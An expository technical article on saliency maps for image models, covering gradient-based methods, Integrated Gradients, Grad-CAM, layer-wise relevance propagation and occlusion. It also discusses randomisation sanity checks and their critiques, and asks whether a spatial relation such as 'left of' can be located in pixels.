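# Saliency maps and abstract concepts: can a relation be located in the pixels of an image?

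## How an image model's output or a learned feature is traced back to pixels

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or small patch of a picture, that records how much each part mattered to a chosen number inside an image model. It is called a heatmap when it is laid over the picture as colour. An attribution method is a procedure that computes such a map from a model and an input. Researchers build these methods because a neural network turns pixels into an answer through millions of multiplications, and the answer alone doesn't show which part of the picture led to it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, argued that a bare yes or no is of limited value to an expert who has to check a classifier's decision and wants to know where the evidence is. A network can also be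 right for a bad reason, like Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do sums but was following the body language of the person asking. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, list exposing such networks as one of the purposes of the whole field.

Suppose a model answers questions about a photograph of a cup standing to the left of a plate. Asked what is on the table, it gives "cup" a high score. Asked where the cup is relative to the plate, it gives "left" a high score. The cup's pixels are the obvious candidate for the source of the first score, but the second has no obvious candidate, because moving the plate to the other side of the cup would change the correct answer without changing the cup's pixels. "Left of" is a relation, a property of two or more things together that none of them has alone. The methods described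 below nevertheless return a score for each place in the image in both cases.

### Inside the model

Many image classifiers take in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a new grid whose numbers are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The pattern might be an edge or, further into the network, a curved handle. Later feature maps are coarser, and each of their cells depends on a wider area of the picture. The last ones often have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell's position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. More generally, a feature is any unit or direction (a weighted combination of units) inside a network that responds to some property of the input.

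A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches instead, 196 of them if each is 16 pixels wide. For each patch it keeps a token, a vector that it updates layer by layer. Tokens exchange information through attention. Every token yields a query, a key and a value, which are vectors too. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the larger the weight with which the other's value enters the first token's update. In matrix form:

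A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns each row of matches into weights that sum to one. An attention head is one such mechanism with its own learned weights, and a layer runs several heads in parallel. Many of these models also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and which the model uses to produce its final answer. Some also have register tokens, which carry no image content of their own and hold information about the whole image. Designers add register tokens, or they arise in training.

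Attention by itself treats the tokens as an unordered set. An image of a cup to the left of a plate can consist of the same patches as one with the cup to the right, so designers add a position encoding, numbers that mark where each patch came from.

### Where a feature is active, and what made it active

An activation map shows where a feature is active. To make one, researchers read the feature's value at every cell or token, arrange the values in their grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture. Attribution is used to look for the inputs that made a single number as high as it is, such as the score for "cup" or the activation of a feature halfway through the network. The two methods can give very different results because, after a few layers of attention, the token that began as the cup's handle may carry information about the plate, so a feature can be active far from the pixels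 that caused it.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, traced a learned feature back to input words in a small language model, Phi-1.5. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in layer 17, then attributed the activation to the words in those sentences, among which words about cold stood out. They then performed an intervention, which means changing the model's internal state and measuring the effect on its output. They switched the neuron off, strongly amplified another that responds to sweets, and gave the model the opening words "Ice bears live in the". The model's completion changed from the Arctic to a candy store. The same method works for the features of an image model, with patches in place of words.

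### Gradients

Write f for the chosen number, x for the picture and x_i for one of the values in it. The simplest score is the gradient:

R_i = ∂f/∂x_i

This is a slope, the rate at which f would rise if the pixel value rose slightly. One backward pass through the network, the computation that also drives training, delivers it for every pixel at once. But a slope measures sensitivity, and sensitivity differs from contribution. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) illustrates this with a linear classifier, f = Σ w_i x_i. The slope at pixel i is the weight w_i whether or not anything is there, while the amount that the pixel added to the sum is w_i x_i. Gradient times input carries that product over to networks:

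R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

The drawback is that an input value of zero always scores zero. On the usual scale, where black is 0, a black cup would be missing from the map. As Arras and colleagues note, the scores depend heavily on how the input is scaled, so shifting the scale to put the background near zero removes the background from the map.

The gradient and gradient times input both fail on a very simple function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses an example equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Here x could be the amount of cup in view and f the model's confidence. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both scores are 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The scores may fail in the same way when a network is already sure of its answer.

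Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input.

R_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from the baseline. For min(x, 1) with baseline 0, the input rises from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. Arras and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 steps for a single picture and discarded the pictures whose error still exceeded one per cent.

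### Completeness and the baseline

The score of 1 in the example equals f(2) − f(0). Integrated Gradients scores always sum to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness.

Σ R_i = f(x) − f(x′)

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.3 represents a contribution of 0.3 to the rise in output from the baseline, and a negative score represents evidence that lowered the output. The coloured picture often loses this information. In a benchmark of 13 methods, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes the absolute value of every score and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 before evaluating them. This makes sense for comparing methods with different scales, but it gives evidence against "cup"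 the same colour as evidence for it.

Completeness also leaves open how to divide the total. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes all of this increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives ½ to each. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. Relations pose a more serious version of this problem, because the output depends on two things jointly and a sum of separate scores has no term for that.

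The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input whose output is close to zero, and for object recognition they use a black image. Arras and colleagues compared baselines on rendered scenes of coloured shapes on a grey floor, measuring the share of a map's total score that falls on the object in question. With the same model and pictures, the share was 0.71 for a grey baseline set to the average colour of the training images and 0.27 for a black one. The choice looks harder still for "left of". A black image removes the cup and the plate as well as their arrangement, so the scores mix the effect of the objects' presence with the effect of their arrangement.

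### Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation

Grad-CAM combines an activation map with a gradient. It works on the feature maps A^k of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one:

α_k = average over all cells of ∂f/∂A^k, H = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Each feature map gets one weight, its average slope. The method adds up the weighted maps, sets negative sums to zero (a function called ReLU), and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The maps are smooth and look sensible, which probably explains some of their popularity, but they are coarse. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, stress that a map cannot resolve detail finer than one cell of its layer, and that averaging the slope over the whole grid dilutes the signal from a small object, such as a tumour that fills a few per cent of a scan. Enlarging the grid also assumes that what a cell holds came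 from the pixels underneath it.

Guided Backpropagation works at the level of pixels. It runs the ordinary gradient computation backward but changes what happens at each ReLU. The ordinary rule passes the slope back if the neuron was on, and blocks it if the neuron was off. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative slope:

R_in = 1[z > 0] × max(0, R_out)

Here z is the neuron's input, 1[z > 0] is 1 if the neuron was on and 0 otherwise, and R_out is the value arriving from the layer above. Only paths along which every step pushed the output up contribute to the final scores. The scores are therefore no longer the slope of any particular function, and they do not sum to the output. For example, min(x, 1) can be written with a ReLU as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the neuron is off, so the score is 0, the same as the plain gradient.

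### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a quantity to hand back. It starts with the full value of f at the output and shares it out among the neurons one layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels:

R_i = Σ_k R_k × (a_i w_ik) / (Σ_h a_h w_hk)

Neuron i contributes a_i w_ik to neuron k in the layer above, where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ik is the weight of the connection. If neuron k has relevance 2 and two neurons below it contributed 3 and −1, they receive relevance 3 and −1, which also sum to 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which papers on LRP call conservation. This corresponds to completeness in Integrated Gradients, with f itself as the total. In practice, bias terms and small stabilising constants absorb some of the relevance.

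A rule can conserve the total and still explain a decision poorly. Bach and colleagues give an example in which every input receives the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the decision. Because conservation does not determine a single rule, LRP is a family of rules. One widely used rule counts only positive contributions, while others add constants to reduce noise. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. This is a fault if the map is meant to show what the output depends on, but it may not be if the map is meant to show how a particular network arrived at "left".

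### Covering part of the picture

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. One covers a region with a grey or black square, runs the model again and records the drop:

R(region) = f(x) − f(x with the region covered)

Sliding the square across the picture fills in the map and takes one run of the model per position. Each value in the map has a direct meaning because it comes from changing the input, but occlusion still misses the flat part of min(x, 1), where reducing x from 2 to 1 changes nothing. Similarly, covering only the cup's body or only its handle may not lower the model's score, because the other part is still visible. For "left of", the error is the opposite. Hiding either object removes the basis for the answer, so the two separate drops can add up to more than the whole score. RISE, a related method, covers the picture with thousands of random masks and averages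 the masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked picture. LIME switches image segments on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map is faithful if it shows what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. If a model recognises cups by their saucers, a faithful map highlights the saucer, which will look wrong to most people. A map that neatly outlines the cup is plausible but misleads them about what the model used. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues encountered this problem in practice, so they treat faithfulness and good localisation as separate properties.

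The usual tests of a saliency map's faithfulness are deletion and insertion. The deletion test replaces pixels with a baseline value, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the model's output as more are removed. A good map makes the output fall fast, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map gives a large area. Achtibat and colleagues use a related measure, the area between two deletion curves, one made by removing the most relevant pixels first and the other by removing the least relevant first.

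All these tests feed the model pictures unlike any it saw in training, so a drop in the output may mean that the removed pixels mattered or just that the picture became strange. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests because they could not separate the two explanations. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) finds that modern vision transformers often keep their answer even when important regions are removed, and that one popular measure, Faithfulness Correlation, was indistinguishable from noise across the models tested. Some of this may be due to the test settings. *Does Explainability Transfer?* also found the measure uninformative, but its benchmark changed 224 values at a time, under half a per cent of the image, and the paper limits the finding to that configuration.

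Localisation tests check whether the map falls on a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels known or assumed to matter. If the mask is an annotator's outline of the object, the test measures plausibility, unless the model is already known to have relied on the object. Such a test can also be very easy to pass. In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lands in a box around the object. Nishankar and colleagues report that a random point hits 61 per cent of the time on their 1,000 photographs. In their tests, Grad-CAM on the Swin transformer hit every time, but its maps had 0.51 of their total score inside the object's exact outline, against 0.18 for a random map.

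### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Methods from the 2010s are still standard. The 13 that Nishankar and colleagues tested in August 2026 include the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, RISE and LIME, along with SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which take the mean and the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. New variants of Grad-CAM, such as *SVD-Fusion CAM*, keep appearing. Attribution also has more uses than before. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists work that relies on it to correct spurious behaviour in vision models and to find the components of a language model that carry out a given task, so an error in the map can now lead to a faulty correction of the model.

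The networks have changed the most. Across the eight in the benchmark, the average correlation between one network's ranking of the methods and another's was 0.35, where 1 would mean that rankings carry over perfectly. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 in the Pointing Game on a convolutional network but only 0.55 on EfficientViT, a transformer with a linear form of attention that needs less computation. That is below the random point's score. *HiLRP* attributes the drop to EfficientViT lacking a final spatial grid, but the benchmark study found that it has one, 7 by 7 cells like Swin's. The study's own explanation is more convincing. Attention has already given every cell access to the whole image, so the map's peak need not lie over what caused it.

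For transformers, a simpler option is to display the attention weights. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the simplest version as a baseline, averaging over all layers and heads the weight that a word of the model's text places on each part of the image. Attention rollout chains the weights through the layers, R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_{L−1}, where A_L holds the weights of layer L averaged over its heads and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues object that such maps are not specific to an output. For a given class token, rollout produces the same map regardless of which class is being explained.

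Relevance propagation for transformers is the more serious attempt. It is difficult because attention multiplies the attention weights A by the values V, and both depend on the input. One approach holds the weights fixed and sends relevance back through the values alone, which explains what information moved but not why it moved from there. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance equally between weights and values, and carries the weights' half through the softmax to the queries and keys. On a standard vision transformer classifying photographs, it scored 6.19 on the area between the two removal curves, compared with 1.54 for Integrated Gradients, 1.31 for rollout and 0.01 for a random map. Most of that lead comes from a noise-damping rule in the ordinary linear layers, since the approach that holds the attention weights fixed reached 6.06 with the same rule.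 Tracing relevance through the queries and keys therefore adds little when the task is to name the main object in a photograph. It would probably matter more for a relation such as "left of", where the model has to combine information from two places, but a test on object labels cannot show whether it does.

Each new network design also needs new rules. When Nishankar and colleagues applied a straightforward extension of these methods to five newer transformers, the relevance deep in the network either fell to exactly zero or grew to several times the output, yet the maps still did well on localisation. *HiLRP* restores a bounded total by breaking the models' attention and downsampling steps into four basic operations, each with its own rule for conserving relevance.

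Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) observed in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP for transformers assign no relevance to the position encoding. In the simplest design, the token entering the first layer is the sum of a content vector E and a position vector P, and the older maps report only the share of E. This matters for the cup and the plate, because one would expect much of the answer to a question about left and right to come from P. Their method gives P its own share, P × R/(P + E), where R is the relevance of the sum. On ImageNet photographs, it improved results on the test that removes the least relevant pixels first by about 4 points on average over three model sizes, but did slightly worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons that remove the most relevant pixels first. These tests again used object labels and included no spatial questions. The method also ends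 by adding the positional share to the content share of the same patch, so a user who sees a brighter patch cannot tell whether the model used its content or its position.

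## Saliency maps of networks with randomised weights

Whereas deletion and insertion tests change the image, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) keeps the image fixed, randomises the network's learned weights, and checks whether the saliency map changes. A network with random weights cannot recognise a cup, so if its map for "cup" matches the trained network's map, the map cannot explain how the trained network recognises cups. The test is probably popular largely because it needs no ground-truth mask, as nobody knows in advance which pixels a real classifier uses.

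### Randomising the weights layer by layer

The main network in the experiment was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues computed a map with the trained weights, replaced the weights of the top layer (which outputs the class scores) with small random numbers, and computed the map again. They then worked down the network block by block, in 17 phases, until they had replaced all the trained weights. They call this cascading randomisation. In separate runs, they randomised one layer and kept all the others, to isolate how much a map depends on that layer. They also tested a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer below. They trained both on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

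They used four measures to compare two maps. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels of each map by score and compare the rankings, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For the ImageNet photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps window by window, and a correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each map. All four are close to 0 when a real gradient map is compared with noise.

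Randomising the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps but not the Guided Backpropagation maps, however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, did not change either. In the paper's example of a child's skeletal X-ray, from a contest to estimate bone age, the Guided Backpropagation map from a trained network is almost indistinguishable from the map from the same network with random weights.

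Two details weaken this division. On SSIM, Grad-CAM scored near the top of the similarity scale, alongside the two failing methods, so it did not pass on every measure. And Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps of both failing methods identical after the randomisation had reached the early layers. With correct code, Guided Backpropagation does respond to the early layers, so the X-ray comparison, which randomised every layer, may overstate the failure. The maps still do not respond to the upper layers, which is damaging because those layers turn general visual features into a particular answer.

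The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised, and the rank correlation of their absolute values stayed high. But when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Researchers had already argued about this split. An earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that this similarity was due to two choices in the analysis, which counted black pixels and ignored the signs of the scores. Both had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, and they defended only that method, on MNIST. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST picture is black. With a black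 baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each black pixel a score of exactly 0 in any network, and shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two random positive maps correlate above 0.8 if half of their pixels are zero in both. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the top layer was random. It did not drop further because every score is multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which does not depend on the weights. When they also kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

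In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues respond by reporting signed and unsigned correlations side by side. They keep the warning about visual inspection, since people look at the coloured picture and seldom at a rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that attribution needs more careful visualisation. For Integrated Gradients, much of the fault lies in how people draw the map, because taking absolute values discards the sign, the part of the score that depends most on what the network learned.

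### Training on shuffled labels

The data test keeps the training procedure but makes the labels meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it predicted the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of them. It could do this only by memorising the pictures, and on new ones it did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels.

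The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs flipped while the digit stayed recognisable. An analyst who saw only one of these maps could easily take it for a sensible explanation from a network that had learned to read digits. The paper points out that if a map of a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it explains nothing about the connection between scans and diagnoses.

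### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, using no model and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of three photographs and found the two strikingly similar for some methods. The most similar were Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least under randomisation. An edge detector would also outline the cup in a photograph, so a crisp outline is very weak evidence that a saliency map for "cup" is faithful.

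A network with one layer shows how edges can get into a map without any learning. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter w over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂f/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl

where k and l run over −1, 0 and 1, and a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area the neighbouring positions are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge the pattern of on and off differs from its surroundings, and the score differs with it. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle holds for deeper networks.

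### Why the upper layers drop out of the map

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a more exact account of Guided Backpropagation. It analyses a network with one layer of many random filters, a ReLU, and a layer of random weights that lead to the class scores. A filter is active for a given patch only if it resembles the patch, meaning that their dot product is positive, so the active filters average out to a scaled copy of the patch. The backward pass adds up these filters, each multiplied by its weight in the layer above. In the ordinary gradient, those weights are negative as often as positive, so the sum cancels into noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the sum approximates the image, whichever class the user asks about.

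The small size of the filters matters, because a few hundred random filters are enough to cover the directions in a small patch but far too few for a whole picture. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better copy than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units. Trained filters, however, respond to some patches and not to others, which leaves gaps in the copy. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised the dense layers above them, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

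Sixt and colleagues found a related failure in several versions of LRP. Under the rule that counts only positive contributions, going down one layer means multiplying the relevance scores by a matrix Z with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix of rank one, which can produce only multiples of a single vector c:

R_bottom = Z₁Z₂…Z_n R_top ≈ λc

The scores at the top then affect only the number λ, and λ disappears when a program rescales the map for display.

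Suppose, for instance, that every layer has two neurons. The first passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 40 per cent to the second, while the second passes on 30 and 70 per cent. In the top layer, the first neuron is the output for "left" and the second is the output for "right". If all the relevance starts at "left", the split three layers down is 0.444 to 0.556. If it starts at "right", the split is 0.417 to 0.583. After six layers the two splits differ by less than 0.001. A user who requested a map for each answer would see almost the same picture, although the two answers exclude each other.

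Real networks come close to this. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a class picked at random. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. The converging methods included Guided Backpropagation, Excitation Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and LRP with the positive-only rule. The simplest LRP rule, which shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions, avoids convergence because its matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network and lets positive and negative relevance mix, also avoids it.

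Practitioners often combine rules, using signed contributions in the dense layers at the top and positive ones in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16 the resulting maps change when the weights are randomised, but Sixt and colleagues found that only the coarse brightness of regions shifts while the fine detail stays fixed. On ResNet-50 combining rules does not solve the problem.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same division. Every method it tested that leaves the gradient computation unmodified responded to the weights, as did DeepLIFT. The theory is still developing. Guided Backpropagation is not a plain product of matrices because it has an extra ReLU. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an account with milder assumptions that covers both Guided Backpropagation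 and LRP.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the failure partly because the standard test pictures show a single object. A map that outlines that object looks right whichever class the user requests. Pictures with two objects, or with two possible relations between them, would have exposed the problem sooner.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Single objects also matter to the main objection of Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else. A trained network should be using the digit, and a random network can respond only to the digit because the rest is black. The two maps may then agree even if the attribution method works perfectly. In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both which trained network the experimenter uses and which pictures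 the maps explain. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the difference between trained and random maps over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(t | x)

S is the map of picture x, M_t the network trained on task t, and M′ the random network.

They then built tasks on which the two maps ought to differ. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some pictures contained a digit plus a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to name the digit and another the added shape. They also joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. They split the classes into two groups and labelled each pair by its picture from the first group. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 0.77 on these pairs. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation maps of trained networks differ clearly from those of random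 ones and highlight the relevant object. Plain gradient maps do the same.

This is good evidence against rejecting Guided Backpropagation based on results from MNIST and ordinary photographs. It does less to answer Sixt and colleagues, because it compares separately trained networks, or a trained network with a random one. The early layers therefore differ as well as the upper ones, and Guided Backpropagation does respond to early layers. A harder test would compare the maps that a single network produces for "espresso" and "baboon" on the same picture. The paper also relies on looking at examples, which Adebayo and colleagues warned about. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully run test may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

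### Noise scores well and the ranking conflicts with occlusion

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to scoring methods by how much their maps change. Five of them also helped introduce LRP, which tends to score poorly on this measure. They ranked methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by cascading randomisation and by an occlusion test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of a picture with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under randomisation, but substantially better under occlusion. Guided Backpropagation also scored well on the rendered scenes of Arras and colleagues.

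Part of the conflict comes from how the test measures similarity. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about 0 and the similarity is tiny, which counts as an excellent result. A generator of random maps that never looked at the network would get nearly the best possible grade. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient may owe some of its good grade to this.

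Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when weights are randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and if those layers do not respond to a stretch of grass, no higher layer can, so the grass should score near zero before and after. Large activations also tend to contribute most to the neurons above them, even when the weights are random. If two groups of neurons are the same size and one has activations at least ten times those of the other, their theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to a randomised neuron. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely affect the output. They show this on a ResNet-34, where the 1,000 class scores before and after correlate strongly. If the output barely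 changes, a faithful map should barely change either.

The occlusion test is not neutral either, as Binder and colleagues concede, because it shows the network partly implausible pictures. Sixt and colleagues cite a stricter test that retrains the network after removing pixels. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly on it, and both did worse than a random map. The results are also less contradictory than they look. On a photograph of one object, a map of whatever strongly activates the convolutional layers will mostly cover that object, and blurring the object will lower the score. Guided Backpropagation can therefore find important regions without showing a user which answer they support.

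### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before the comparison, so that noise in a method's maps no longer improves its score. They also randomised from the bottom up, which stops intact lower layers from preserving the old pattern. The similarity scores of the gradient-based methods rose most, as the noise argument predicts. But the gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for a small part of it.

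Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two maps. It measures the entropy H of each map's scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values, and records the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

q = (H(random) − H(trained)) / H(trained)

This version of the test assumes that a network with randomised weights should yield a less orderly map. Guided Backpropagation now ranks above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. Purely random maps score lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP still ranks below them.

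To compare the tests' reliability, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the images and networks slightly and then severely. They scored each test between 0 and 1 for staying stable in the mild case and reacting in the severe one. A repaired version came first in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, often by less than a standard deviation. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the repaired versions between 0.53 and 0.74, so the repairs help, but the tests are still mediocre. The maps from all the attribution methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method, including Guided Backpropagation, passes a test that only requires the weights to have some effect.

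### What a pass or a failure licenses

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only for that yes-or-no question. This is sound if the user also checks which layers have an effect and whether randomising them changed the output. A method whose maps do not depend on the upper layers is unsuitable for explaining why a network answered "left" and not "right", or for debugging those layers. It may still be usable where the upper layers matter little. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features are predictive and the whole brain is affected, so the map has no conflicting evidence to separate.

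Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, which is also true of a map that depends on them in a useless way. Small modifications can make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the labels and sets some pixels to zero, after which gradient times input and LRP both pass. This may have improved the maps, but passing the test does not show that the remaining pixels are the ones the network used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls the weight and label randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

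Papers from 2026 still run the weight test, often with an explicit caveat. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to Aurora, a weather model, and the Integrated Gradients and RISE maps became nearly constant once all the weights were random. The paper treats this result as necessary for trust but says it does not establish scientific validity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random instead of working from the top layer down.

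Whether a map passes the test can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical vision transformer with a built-in map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of LRP kept a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three dense layers of VGG-16 were randomised, while its SSIM fell to around 0.5. *Playing the Network Backward* omits SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticised it, and reports HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values. This only partly solves the problem, because noise also lowers rank correlations and absolute values hide changes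 of sign.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based weather models, adds a comparison that addresses the edge-detector problem more directly. It correlates the trained network's map with the random network's map, and then correlates each map with the input. If both maps follow the input closely, their resemblance to each other may come from the input and have little to do with what the network learned.

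## Saliency maps that change when the prediction does not

Besides randomising the network and checking that the saliency map changes, we can change something that should make no difference and check that the map stays the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) reports an unusually clean version of this second test, in which the network computes exactly the same answer before and after the change.

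### A shift that the network cancels

One test adds a constant to every input and adjusts the bias in the first layer to cancel it. Suppose a neuron has weight w = 2, no bias and input x = 0.5. Its output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and gradient times input is also 2 × 0.5 = 1. Now add 1 to every input and set the bias to −2. The output is still 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1 and the gradient is still 2, but gradient times input is now 2 × 1.5 = 3. The score has tripled, although the neuron's output for every picture is the same as before.

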